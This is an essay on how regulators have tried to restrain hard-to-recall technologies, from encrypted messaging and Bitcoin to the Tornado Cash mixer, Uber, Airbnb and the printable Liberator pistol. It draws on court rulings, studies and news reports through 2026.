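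The main fight is now over messages without end-to-end encryption. At least nine governments want to let companies search these for known abuse material, new material and grooming. Parliament wants searches limited to known material and particular users, with a judge's approval. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reported that the Council was considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators. Nearly 600 scientists signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a page by a longstanding campaigner against the proposal. But the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, told the Irish government that delay puts children at risk, according to *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O’Keeffe, 2026). Negotiators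 hope to finish on 8 December.

| Place | Measure | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Order to write unlocking software | The FBI dropped its case in 2016, and no higher court has ruled |
| Australia | Assistance and Access Act, 2018 | It remains law, with its ban on systemic weaknesses |
| United Kingdom | Notice to Apple | The tribunal has confirmed it but has yet to rule on its legality |
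| European Union | Permanent law on abuse material | Talks continue, with no duty to decrypt in the provisional text |

### Protection by users, or a few companies to order?

People in Britain and the European Union use the same phones and largely the same apps, but the outcomes differed, which suggests that mass adoption alone can't defeat a restriction. The procedure for making the restriction seems to explain much of the difference. The EU proposal had to pass through a public legislature, so opponents had more than four years to organise. A British minister could act in secret under an existing law, with a judge's approval. Users can't resist an order they don't know about, so secrecy weakens a constituency of any size. The tribunal's November ruling matters for that reason, even though it left the notice in place.

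Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 gave the communications regulator a power to require scanning that could cover encrypted messages. WhatsApp and Signal said they would leave Britain rather than weaken their encryption. Ministers kept the power but told Parliament that the regulator would use it only when scanning was "technically feasible". Tens of millions of British people used WhatsApp, whereas Apple's Advanced Data Protection was an optional setting that users had to find and turn on, so a government could force it out with far less political risk. One pair of cases can't prove that wide use protected WhatsApp, especially since the legal powers also differed.

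Threatening to leave a country gives a company with many users leverage, but actually leaving gives the government part of what it wants. Martin concludes that Apple effectively complied with the British notice by withdrawing the feature. Governments in other countries have been more willing to see companies leave. Apple removed WhatsApp and Signal from its Chinese app store in April 2024 on the government's orders. India requires large messaging services to identify the first sender of a message in certain serious cases. WhatsApp told a Delhi court, also in April 2024, that it would leave India if it had to break its encryption. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* notes that the Indian rule still applied in November 2026.

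The EU's decision to drop mandatory scanning of encrypted messages comes close to legal foreclosure, because encrypted messaging was already widely used when legislators gave up the restriction, but the recorded reasons are mostly about rights. Parliament made protection for encryption a condition of discussing detection, and a French representative described giving up such scanning as a concession to Parliament. Widespread use probably made Parliament's position easier to hold, since voters already had encrypted messaging on their phones, but it would be hard to show that this decided the outcome.

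The concentration of messaging in a few companies helps the authorities. According to Reuter, only five companies carry out the EU's voluntary scanning: Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo. A rule that applies to those five covers an enormous number of conversations. It doesn't cover a careful criminal who installs an independent program, so its value depends on how many offenders use whatever app is already on their phone. The volume of reports from the large platforms suggests that a great many do.

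### Widely used cryptography can still be weak

All of these disputes rest on the assumption that the encryption works. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, through tests of unreleased AI models, each had independently found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws had been there since the methods were created, but were not publicly known despite years of widespread use.

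The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They have not named the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether Tor or any messaging app is affected. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that rely on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to those standards over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

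Central control makes this kind of repair easier. Signal began adding post-quantum protection in 2023 and Apple added it to iMessage in 2024, through ordinary updates that most people installed without noticing. Both combine post-quantum algorithms with the older ones, so an attacker has to break both to read messages. But no update can protect messages already intercepted, because an agency that recorded the encrypted traffic can keep it until it finds a way to read it.

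## Cryptocurrencies, 2008 to 2026

Satoshi Nakamoto, the still unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, wanted a form of money that nobody ran, unlike the encrypted messaging that Apple and Meta can repair or weaken because they run it. When a member of a cryptography mailing list objected that cryptography would not solve political problems, Nakamoto (2008), in *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, agreed but hoped to "gain a new territory of freedom for several years". Nakamoto wrote that governments were "good at cutting off the heads" of centrally controlled networks such as Napster, but that Gnutella and Tor "seem to be holding their own".

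In July 2008, months before Bitcoin appeared, the operators of e-gold, a company whose customers paid each other in claims on gold bars, pleaded guilty to money laundering and to transmitting money without a licence. Nakamoto clearly meant Bitcoin to withstand governments, but mentioned no forthcoming restriction in the message, and the laws that ended e-gold were already in force. There is little evidence that Bitcoin, though an irreversible deployment, was a preemptive release.

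### A ledger with no operator

Digital money has an obvious problem, which is that people can copy a file. If a coin were just a file, Alice could pay Bob and Carol with the same one. A bank prevents this by keeping a ledger of who owns what. Bitcoin instead gives a copy of the ledger to every computer, or node, that takes part, and anyone can run a node. The nodes then need a way to agree on which payments happened and in what order:

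- Alice signs a payment with her private key and sends it to a few nodes. They check the signature and her balance, then pass the payment on.
- Nodes called miners collect recent payments into a block. Each block contains a hash of the previous block, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Changing an old payment would change every later fingerprint.
- To add a block, a miner must find a number that gives the block a hash below a certain target. Nobody knows a faster method than guessing. The winner collects new bitcoins and fees.
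- The other nodes check the block and build on it. If two versions of the ledger exist, they follow the one that took the most guessing to produce.

Nodes can leave and rejoin whenever they like, Nakamoto explained, because the longest chain tells them what happened while they were away.

To reverse a payment, an attacker has to build a rival chain and overtake the real one. If the attacker has a share *q* of the computing power and everyone else has *p* = 1 − *q*, the chance of ever catching up from *z* blocks behind is (*q*/*p*)ᶻ when *q* is smaller than *p*, and 1 otherwise. An attacker with 10% of the power who is six blocks behind has a chance of (1/9)⁶, or about one in 530,000. With 40%, the chance is about 9%. The system is therefore secure only if honest participants hold most of the computing power. A sceptic on the mailing list, to whom Nakamoto replied, pointed out that criminals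 already controlled networks of 100,000 hijacked machines.

Ordering one miner, or every miner in one country, to stop leaves the others running. Bitcoin's software also adjusts to lost computing power. Every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks, it resets the difficulty of mining so that blocks take ten minutes on average. If half the computing power disappeared just after a reset, blocks would take twenty minutes on average until the next reset, four weeks later, restored the ten-minute pace.

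None of this protected Bitcoin when it was tiny, because a government could have cheaply assembled more computing power than all the honest miners had. Nakamoto seems to have understood the danger. In December 2010, after PayPal cut off WikiLeaks, some users wanted to send bitcoins to WikiLeaks. Nakamoto asked them not to, arguing that the project needed to grow gradually.

### Exchanges, banks and stablecoins

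Few landlords accept bitcoins, so most people who own them eventually want ordinary money. They usually get it from an exchange that has an office, employees and a bank account, which made exchanges the main gatekeepers.

In March 2013 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, issued guidance on how existing law applied to virtual currencies. It could do this without a new statute or any change to Bitcoin. Somebody who buys bitcoins to spend them is a user and doesn't have to register. A business that exchanges them for customers is a money transmitter, so it must register, run an anti-money-laundering programme, keep records and report suspicious transactions. In practice, this means asking customers for identification.

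Identity checks reveal more about Bitcoin payments than about cash payments, because anyone can read the whole ledger and neither governments nor thieves can erase it. Once an exchange has linked one address to a named customer, investigators can often follow that customer's other payments, including ones made years earlier. In February 2022 American agents seized bitcoins worth $3.6 billion that a hacker had stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016.

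Exchanges did not always obey, and some moved abroad to avoid the rules. Binance, the largest, claimed for years to have no headquarters, but a company with more than 100 million customers could not stay beyond the reach of the dollar system for long. It pleaded guilty in the United States in November 2023 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, served four months in prison.

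The European Union wrote a new law for these intermediaries, the Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA). It has applied in full since December 2024 and requires exchanges and similar firms to obtain a licence, which is valid in all member states. MiCA excludes services that run with no intermediary at all, so it roughly covers the services that regulators can reach.

Stablecoins are easier to regulate than Bitcoin. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. The promise depends on a company holding reserves in banks. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, did not seek authorisation under MiCA, so the big exchanges stopped offering its dollar token to European customers. Tether operates outside the EU, but it reached European customers through firms that needed a licence.

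In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires issuers to hold a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of stablecoins. It also requires them to be technically able to freeze or destroy tokens when they receive a lawful order. This second requirement is close to what Zittrain expected after Grokster, that the law would require developers to build software somebody can still control after users have it. Issuers accepted this requirement readily, since most could already freeze tokens and wanted the legitimacy. The act takes effect by January 2027.

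### China's ban

China is the best test of what happens when a powerful state tries to remove Bitcoin. Mining is the most physical part of the system, and officials can find the warehouses of specialised machines and the enormous amounts of electricity it needs. In 2021 China had about half of the world's Bitcoin mining, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*. The government ordered miners to stop in May and June of that year.

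The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) used data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their rewards, to estimate where miners were located.

| Period | China's reported share of world mining |
|---|---|
| Before the ban | About half |
| July and August 2021 | Zero |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

The zero is almost certainly wrong. Nobody could find or build hidden sites on that scale within a month, so the Cambridge researchers think many miners never stopped, but hid their location behind foreign proxy servers until they felt safer, then switched to proxies inside China and reappeared in the figures. The researchers already knew that proxies could distort the data, because Germany and Ireland regularly showed up with 3% and 2% of world mining, and they know of no significant mining in either country.

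The Cambridge figures imply that the computing power reported from China rose by about 30% between September and January, but that China's share fell slightly because mining elsewhere grew faster.

China's 2021 ban cut its share of Bitcoin mining by more than half, and most of the miners who had operated openly, at big sites beside coal plants and dams, left the country. The US share rose from about 11% in January 2021 to 38% a year later. Kazakhstan's share reached 18% in August 2021, before power cuts led its government to tighten its rules on mining.

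The ban disrupted the Bitcoin network as a whole only briefly. Total computing power reached its low on 27 June 2021, and in early July the software cut the mining difficulty by about 28%, the largest drop in Bitcoin's history. Computing power had almost recovered by late December and reached a new record in February 2022. Payments slowed for a few weeks, but no bitcoins disappeared.

China also restricted trading. It closed domestic exchanges in 2017 and declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal in September 2021. Chinese officials said that the yuan's share of Bitcoin trading fell from over 90% to under 1% after the exchanges closed, but the earlier figure was inflated because exchanges charged no fees, which made it cheap for traders to trade with themselves. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that people in mainland China still handled about $86 billion of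 it in the year to June 2023, much of it through informal dealers.

China achieved a partial reversal at home, but its ban only moved mining elsewhere. If Beijing wanted to protect its power grid and its controls on moving money out of the country, it got much of what it wanted. But even control over half of world mining was not enough to end Bitcoin, and China gave up that control by driving miners to other countries.

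### A mixer nobody can alter

Bitcoin's public ledger is a problem for honest people too, because anyone who learns a person's address can see how much money that person has. The same is true of Ethereum, a later blockchain (a shared ledger built from linked blocks) that can also store and run programs called smart contracts. Tornado Cash, which a small group of developers launched in 2019, is a set of smart contracts that hides the link between a payment's source and its destination.

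Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, describe how a user moves one unit of ether, Ethereum's currency, through it:

1. The user's computer generates a random secret and calculates a hash of it. The user sends one ether and the hash to the program, which adds the hash to a public list.
2. The user waits while other people deposit the same amount.
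3. From a new address, the user submits a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that the user knows the secret behind one of the hashes on the list, without showing which one. The program checks the proof and pays out one ether.

Everyone deposits the same fixed amounts, so an observer can't match payments by size. If a pool holds 1,000 unclaimed deposits and users are careful, a guess about which deposit funded a withdrawal has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, which rises to one in 100 if 900 depositors leave. A user's privacy therefore depends on how many other people have deposits in the pool, and this dependence turned out to be the program's weak point.

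At first, the developers could change the main programs. In 2020 they gave up that ability in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants, after which nobody could alter, remove or control the pools. This was an unusually pure form of irreversible deployment, because the developers could no longer control even the working service, not just copies of the code. It may also have been legally attractive, because FinCEN had said in 2019 that a person who merely supplies anonymising software is not a money transmitter, whereas one who runs an anonymising service is.

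Criminals used Tornado Cash as well. North Korean hackers stole more than $600 million in cryptocurrency from the Ronin network in early 2022 and sent much of it through the mixer. On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. OFAC had never before sanctioned a program of this kind.

### What the sanctions did to its use

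The programs kept running, but most of their users left. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that daily deposits fell by about 83% in the first weeks. On the day of the announcement, 230 addresses withdrew 48,900 ether. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, found that transactions fell by about 72%. Cristodaro and colleagues also studied two other blockchains and found a drop of more than 90% within a month on all three.

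The studies differ on how much money stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that balances recovered past their earlier level in every pool except the one with the largest deposits, and concluded that Tornado Cash remained usable. Cristodaro and colleagues found that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months. The largest pool could explain part of the difference, because its 100-ether deposits dominate any total. It can't explain all of it, because Cristodaro and colleagues report no lasting rebound in any measure.

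Tornado Cash still worked and no one could change it, but people stopped using it, mostly because the services they relied on to reach it cut off access. Popular wallets, the apps people use to hold cryptocurrency, blocked the mixer or showed warnings. Firms that relay users' requests to the blockchain refused to pass on those meant for the mixer. GitHub removed the source code for a time. Circle, which issues a dollar stablecoin, could still disable its own coins inside the pools, and it froze about $75,000 of them.

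The fall was almost as steep on the two blockchains with weaker ties to American companies. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that wallets used the same compliance software everywhere. The departures then led to more departures, because each person who left made the mixer less private for those who stayed.

The researchers could not see how many users moved to other tools, and they had no similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison. The users who stayed may also have mattered most. Between 9 August and 1 October 2022, 487 addresses deposited ether worth $62.6 million, an average of nearly $130,000 each. North Korea also had other ways to move money. After its hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, they moved much of it through THORChain, a decentralised exchange.

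### Could the network itself refuse?

Ethereum's operators could enforce the sanctions by leaving Tornado Cash payments out of the ledger, and some did. Ethermine, which had processed more of these payments than any other mining pool, stopped processing them after the announcement.

In September 2022 Ethereum replaced mining with a system in which the network picks a participant, called a proposer, to add each new block. Proposers mostly buy ready-made blocks from specialist builders. A new block normally appears every 12 seconds, so if a fraction *c* of blocks excludes Tornado Cash transactions, a user waits on average 12/(1 − *c*) seconds for one that doesn't. Even if 90% of blocks exclude them, the wait averages only two minutes, so exclusion amounts to a ban only when it is nearly unanimous.

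Refusal to process Tornado Cash transactions was never close to unanimous, but fewer builders remained willing to include them. Brownworth and colleagues found that large builders began excluding the mixer after a federal judge in Texas upheld the sanctions in August 2023, leaving two builders responsible for over half of the blocks that included it. According to *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, the two largest proposers handled about 40% of all blocks and kept accepting Tornado Cash transactions. From August 2023, nearly all of their blocks containing these transactions came from a single firm, Titan Builder.

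Blocks that included Tornado Cash transactions paid 15% to 23% less in fees than other blocks, so the researchers think the proposers who chose them did so on principle rather than for money. The system was designed to make censorship unprofitable, but it was relying on a few large firms' dislike of censorship.

### The programs win in court

Six users sued the Treasury, and Coinbase, the largest American exchange, paid for the case. An appeals court ruled for the users in November 2024. The sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. Writing for the court in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Willett (2024) reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that ownership involves being able to exclude others. He concluded that no one owned the unalterable pools because no one could exclude others from them.

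The trial court had compared the programs to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. He also noted that the sanctions did not physically stop the North Koreans from withdrawing their money.

The ruling directly rewarded irreversibility, but it was narrow. It did not decide whether the group behind Tornado Cash could be sanctioned as an organisation, or protect programs that someone can still change. Willett conceded that letting uncontrollable technology escape sanctions had real downsides, and he invited Congress to update a law from 1977. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points out that developers who keep the ability to fix their programs may leave them open to sanctions, and that the ruling therefore favours code that nobody can repair.

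The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. It cited "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, and asked the trial court to treat the case as over. The users who had sued wanted a binding judgment, and the judge gave them one in April. By then the sanctions had already reduced use of Tornado Cash, and few people came back. Cristodaro and colleagues mention a partial recovery in their summary, but their weekly figures to June 2025 show no clear increase.

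### The authors do not

Unalterable code did much less for the people who wrote it.

| Date | The programs | The developers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | OFAC sanctions them | Dutch police arrest Alexey Pertsev |
| August 2023 | A Texas judge upholds the sanctions | US prosecutors charge Roman Storm and Roman Semenov |
| May 2024 | They keep running | A Dutch court sentences Pertsev to five years and four months |
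| November 2024 | An appeals court rules that they are not property | The US charges remain |
| March 2025 | OFAC delists them | Semenov stays on the sanctions list |
| August 2025 | They keep running | A New York jury convicts Storm on one of three counts |

The Dutch court convicted Pertsev of laundering about $1.2 billion. He argued that he could not control what users did with an autonomous program. The judges ruled that he and his colleagues had chosen to build it that way, without effective safeguards against laundering, and were responsible for the result. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 he left prison with an electronic tag to prepare his case.

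Storm's jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business but could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions (Willkie, *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted*, 2025). He faces up to five years in prison. Prosecutors could retry him on the other two charges, and he asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) sensibly advises developers and operators of mixers to find out whether they need a licence. A licence alone would not have answered the case against Storm, because before the trial prosecutors had dropped the claim that he failed to register. They still alleged that he knowingly helped to move criminal money, which the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York put at more than $1 billion in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing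 Service Convicted*.

The prosecution could also point to parts of the service outside the pools that someone could change or switch off. The developers maintained the website that most people used to reach the mixer, and they had created a system of relayers, intermediaries who pay a user's transaction fee so that the new address needs no traceable money of its own. Like Grokster's founders, Storm faced legal trouble for what he did in connection with the software and what he knew at the time.

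Operators who hold customers' money have an even weaker defence. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran an older mixer that held its customers' money. In November 2025 the two developers of Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin privacy tool, received prison sentences of five and four years.

Prosecution can't undo a release, but developers who expect prison may never publish, or may publish anonymously, as Nakamoto did. The Justice Department reduced this threat in August 2025, when a senior official said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime and that the department would not bring new charges like Storm's where software was truly decentralised. This was a policy statement, which a later administration could reverse.

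### Technology or political money?

American policy changed quickly in 2025. President Trump ordered a strategic reserve of cryptocurrencies and held a summit for industry leaders at the White House in March, according to Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped many of its cases against cryptocurrency firms, according to Decrypt's *Tornado Cash cleared*. Congress repealed a tax-reporting rule for decentralised exchanges in April and passed the GENIUS Act in July, by 68 votes to 30 in the Senate and 308 to 122 in the House. Trump also pardoned Ross Ulbricht of Silk Road and Changpeng Zhao of Binance.

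Irreversibility can't explain this change in US policy, because Bitcoin was just as hard to shut down in 2023, when the SEC sued Coinbase and Binance, as it was in 2025. It also didn't stop China from banning the same software.

The industry's political spending did change. Fairshake, a campaign group funded mainly by Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $130 million with its affiliates on the 2024 elections. About $40 million of that went to opposing Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and who lost his seat. Cryptocurrency's constituency was rich but fairly small. A Federal Reserve survey found that only about 7% of American adults had held or used cryptocurrency in 2023.

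The effect of the industry's political spending is easy to overstate. Fairshake backed many candidates who were going to win anyway, and Ohio had been moving towards the Republicans for years. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the exchange FTX, gave about $40 million in the 2022 elections, but this did not prevent a crackdown after FTX collapsed that November. Trump's family had its own cryptocurrency business by late 2024, which gave him a separate reason to favour the industry, and any Treasury secretary has reason to support stablecoin issuers because they buy a lot of US government debt. But legislators of both parties had seen Brown's defeat, and the threat of similar spending against them could influence them even if it was never carried out.

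Comparing several technologies helps to separate money from irreversibility.

| Technology | Can its maker withdraw it? | Political backing | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | No | Strong in the US by 2024 | Lawful there, with regulated exchanges |
| Dollar stablecoins | Largely, by freezing tokens | Strong | Lawful under the GENIUS Act |
| Tornado Cash | No | Moderate, from part of the industry | Delisted, but developers convicted |
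| Monero | No | Weak | Lawful to hold, but many exchanges dropped it |
| Libra | Yes | One very rich company | Abandoned before launch |

Monero, which hides senders, recipients and amounts by default, is at least as irreversible as Bitcoin. Yet EU law will ban exchanges from handling such coins starting in July 2027, and few politicians have objected. By contrast, dollar stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze, received the most favorable law of any cryptocurrency.

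The failure of Libra suggests that political backing does not fully explain how other cryptocurrencies avoided bans. Facebook announced Libra in June 2019 with Visa, Mastercard and PayPal as partners. All three left within four months, after regulators and legislators objected, and the project sold its remaining assets in January 2022. Facebook had far more money than the whole Bitcoin industry had in 2013, but it lacked millions of people who already owned its currency and would lose from a ban.

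Bitcoin's design gave it time to acquire those owners. From 2009 to about 2013 it had no lobbyists and few respectable users, and a company offering the same thing could well have been shut down, as e-gold was. Bitcoin had no company to close, so regulators licensed the exchanges instead, which helped create the firms that later funded Fairshake. Ride-hailing companies also grew first and lobbied afterwards, but they relied on investors' money, rather than their design, to gain that time.

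## Ride-hailing, short-term rentals and printable guns, 2009 to 2025

Uber, which started in 2009, relied on its users rather than its technology to protect it from regulation. The printable pistol that a Texas law student released in 2013 was the opposite case, because nobody could recall the files but few people would have missed them.

### Regulatory entrepreneurship

Pollman and Barry apply their term, regulatory entrepreneurship, to a line of business rather than to a whole company. Google's self-driving cars count as regulatory entrepreneurship because they could make money only if states changed their road laws, but its search engine doesn't, since it was plainly legal. The change doesn't have to be formal, because a company gains as much when officials credibly promise not to enforce a rule as it would if the rule were repealed.

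The first tactic is to operate in a legal grey area. Uber argued that taxi rules did not cover it because it was a technology company that connected riders with drivers. When regulators in San Francisco told it to stop, it reportedly ignored them. The second tactic is to grow "too big to ban". Uber once cut fares by 25% in San Francisco and Los Angeles and paid drivers the difference, losing money on those rides to gain users quickly.

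The third tactic is to mobilise those users. After Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its customers the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds wrote to him. Uber also hired lobbyists. Within 48 hours, the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave the drivers alone.

Pollman and Barry expect the strategy to work best under these conditions:

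- The company can add users quickly and cheaply, contacts them often, and knows where they live, so it can direct their complaints to the right politician.
- Its users include affluent people, whose views best predict changes in American policy, and working people with sympathetic stories.
- The penalty is a fine on the company rather than prison for its executives.
- The rule is local or from a single state, so the company can choose where to fight and survive a defeat.
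- Elected politicians make the decision, not judges.

Uber's response in France shows why the penalty matters. The company paid its drivers' fines in Paris and kept advertising, but suspended its cheapest service there in July 2015, days after police detained two of its executives.

The last condition helps explain why Napster's tens of millions of users did not save it when record companies sued in federal court. Kang, in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*, notes that private plaintiffs care very little about a defendant's popularity. He defends the strategy, when used against elected governments, as a kind of referendum, because it forces officials to decide openly whether old rules, some of which protect existing firms from competition, still deserve support. The comparison is weaker when a company subsidises fares for the people whose support it needs. Kang accepts that the public may side with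 the regulators, or change its mind later, as happened in New York.

### New York's cap on Uber

By July 2015 Uber was dispatching 25,000 cars in New York City, up from under 100 four years earlier, according to WNYC's *Uber and City Broker an 11th Hour Deal* (2015). The city had about 13,000 yellow taxis. Mayor Bill de Blasio, who blamed Uber for worsening congestion, backed a bill to limit the company's growth to 1%, or about 250 cars, during a year-long study.

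Uber put a "de Blasio" option in its app that showed a 25-minute wait for every ride and led users to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 e-mails in five days. In television advertisements, Uber featured drivers who said it had rescued their finances, and it accused the mayor of favouring taxi owners, who were among his biggest donors. On 22 July, the day before the council was due to vote, the city dropped the proposed cap. In return, Uber agreed to a four-month study and promised to share more data about its rides. Officials could still impose a cap if Uber broke the agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York City strikes Uber deal* (2015).

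Bloomberg News' *New York approves first U.S. cap on Uber, app-based cab drivers* (2018) later reported that the council had voted against the cap in 2015, but reports from that week show that it never voted on one. Council staff told WNYC that the bill would have passed. Uber had also approached City Hall to reopen talks two nights before the vote, so it may have been less confident than its advertising suggested. Even so, the mayor's position weakened visibly during Uber's campaign, and it is hard to think of another reason for him to drop a bill that had the votes. The resulting legal foreclosure lasted only three years, until the city approved a cap in 2018.

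Estimates of the 2015 fleet vary, partly because some count only Uber's cars. By August 2018 New York had about 80,000 Uber and Lyft cars, according to WGBH (2018). That month the city council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing new licences for a year, except for wheelchair-accessible vehicles, and to have the city's taxi regulator set minimum pay for drivers. Uber again e-mailed millions of customers, warning of higher prices and unreliable service. Gothamist's *New York City Council Passes Year-Long Cap On Uber* (2018) reports that the council's speaker, Corey Johnson, said the council had made the wrong decision in 2015.

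Uber's opponents had become better organised and more sympathetic. The price of a medallion, the permit needed to run a yellow cab, had fallen from more than $1 million to less than $200,000. At least six drivers had killed themselves within a year, some after citing money troubles, and a drivers' group with 19,000 members demonstrated regularly outside City Hall. Uber could no longer count on its own drivers' support. A study had found that about 85% of app drivers earned less than $17.22 an hour, and a freeze meant less competition for anyone who already had a licence. Johnson stressed that the law took no existing service away from riders, but that had also been true of the 2015 bill, so the drivers' change of side probably mattered more.

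The pause, originally set for one year, is still in force. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026) counted 103,618 licensed vehicles, including traditional car services, 14% fewer than in August 2019. Uber and Lyft nevertheless provided 22.1 million trips in December 2025, 4.9% more than a year earlier. The outcome is containment, since Uber operates lawfully under vehicle limits and pay rules. But the company kept much of what it gained from the delay, because the council froze a fleet at least three times as large as the one de Blasio had tried to limit.

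A ride-hailing service can be withdrawn easily, as happened in Austin, Texas. In May 2016 the city's voters rejected a measure that would have removed fingerprint checks for drivers, although Uber and Lyft had spent more than $8 million supporting it. Both companies switched off their apps in the city two days later. They returned in May 2017, after the Texas legislature replaced the city's rules with looser statewide ones. Political support in the legislature, rather than any difficulty in removing their technology, protected them from Austin's rules.

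### Airbnb's listings in New York

Airbnb, which lets people rent out homes to travellers, had broken New York's rules on a large scale for years. A 2010 state law banned most rentals of whole apartments for less than 30 days in buildings with three or more homes. But inspectors had to catch hosts one at a time, and listings multiplied, which in practice foreclosed effective regulation for more than a decade. Bradley Tusk, who had advised Uber in the 2015 fight, said in Kellogg Insight's *How Uber Took Manhattan* (2017) that Airbnb had "misplayed New York" and that the law made it effectively impossible for the company to operate there. That was true of the law's text, but Airbnb kept operating and earned $85 million in net revenue from the city in 2022, according to Fortune (2024).

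New York City's Local Law 18, adopted in early 2022, requires hosts to register with the city and bars booking platforms from processing payments for short stays in unregistered homes. A host must normally live in the home, be there during the stay and take no more than two guests. According to The Real Deal, Airbnb called this a de facto ban and sued, but a judge dismissed the case in August 2023 and the law took effect on 5 September.

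Figures on the results of New York City's 2023 crackdown on short-term rentals come from several sources. Fortune used figures from the data firm AirDNA, while WNYC's *These Bed-Stuy blocks lost 80% of their Airbnbs* (2024) used journalists' review of Airbnb's site. CRE Daily's *NYC Short-Term Rentals Still Down 85% Since 2023 Crackdown* gives the city's figures, and Hospitality Net gives Airbnb's.

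| Source | Before enforcement | Afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | About 21,800 short-term Airbnb listings (implied by the fall) | 3,700 in August 2024 | 83% |
| WNYC | More than 12,000 Airbnb apartments | Fewer than 2,000 in September 2024 | 85% |
| CRE Daily | About 23,000 listings on all platforms | 3,500 registered hosts in June 2026 | 85% |
| Hospitality Net | About 17,000 Airbnb listings outside Manhattan | 1,400 | 92% |

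These figures measure different things. A registered host isn't the same as a listing, and some owners stayed on Airbnb by switching to stays of 30 days or more, which the law allows. But all four show a fall of more than 80%, which is a clear reversal, and the legal market has barely grown since. City Limits' *Short-Term Rental Registrations Surpass 3,500 for First Time Since City Overhaul* (2026) reports that registrations passed 3,500 in September 2026.

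Enforcement worked because nearly every booking passed through a few companies that could check a registration number before taking payment. Kraakman calls intermediaries in this role "bouncers". An owner can still advertise privately, but then has to find guests and win their trust without Airbnb's reviews and payment system.

In 2015 Airbnb and its supporters defeated a San Francisco ballot measure against short-term rentals. The company spent $8.4 million, and its volunteers knocked on 285,000 doors. In New York, however, the city council made the decision, and hotels, their workers' union and tenant groups wanted the restriction. Most of Airbnb's guests also couldn't vote in the city because they were visitors, whereas many of Uber's riders could. A company's number of users may matter less than how many of them vote where the rule is made.

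Airbnb's *NYC's rules one year later* argues that the law raised prices for travellers without helping housing. On 30 November 2026, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, appealed for permission to offer rentals in hosts' primary homes if their leases allow it. *Mamdani's admin shuts down Airbnb CEO's comeback push* (Chu, 2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration rejected the appeal, and EconoTimes' *NYC Keeps Short-Term-Rental Rules as Chesky Seeks Primary-Home Rentals* (2026) reports that the city is not seeking any change.

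### The Liberator and its files

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student at the University of Texas, posted the design of a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. A 3D printer could make 15 of its 16 parts, and the other, the firing pin, was an ordinary nail. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times within two days. The State Department then told Wilson's group, Defense Distributed, to take them down, citing the arms-export rules that had once covered PGP. Wilson complied, but copies were already on the Pirate Bay.

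The evidence of Wilson's intent makes this a preemptive release. He said openly that he wanted to make gun control futile. Politicians were debating new gun laws after the Sandy Hook school shooting of December 2012, and New York had just tightened its limit on magazine capacity. Wilson's group printed a 30-round rifle magazine and named it after the state's governor, Andrew Cuomo.

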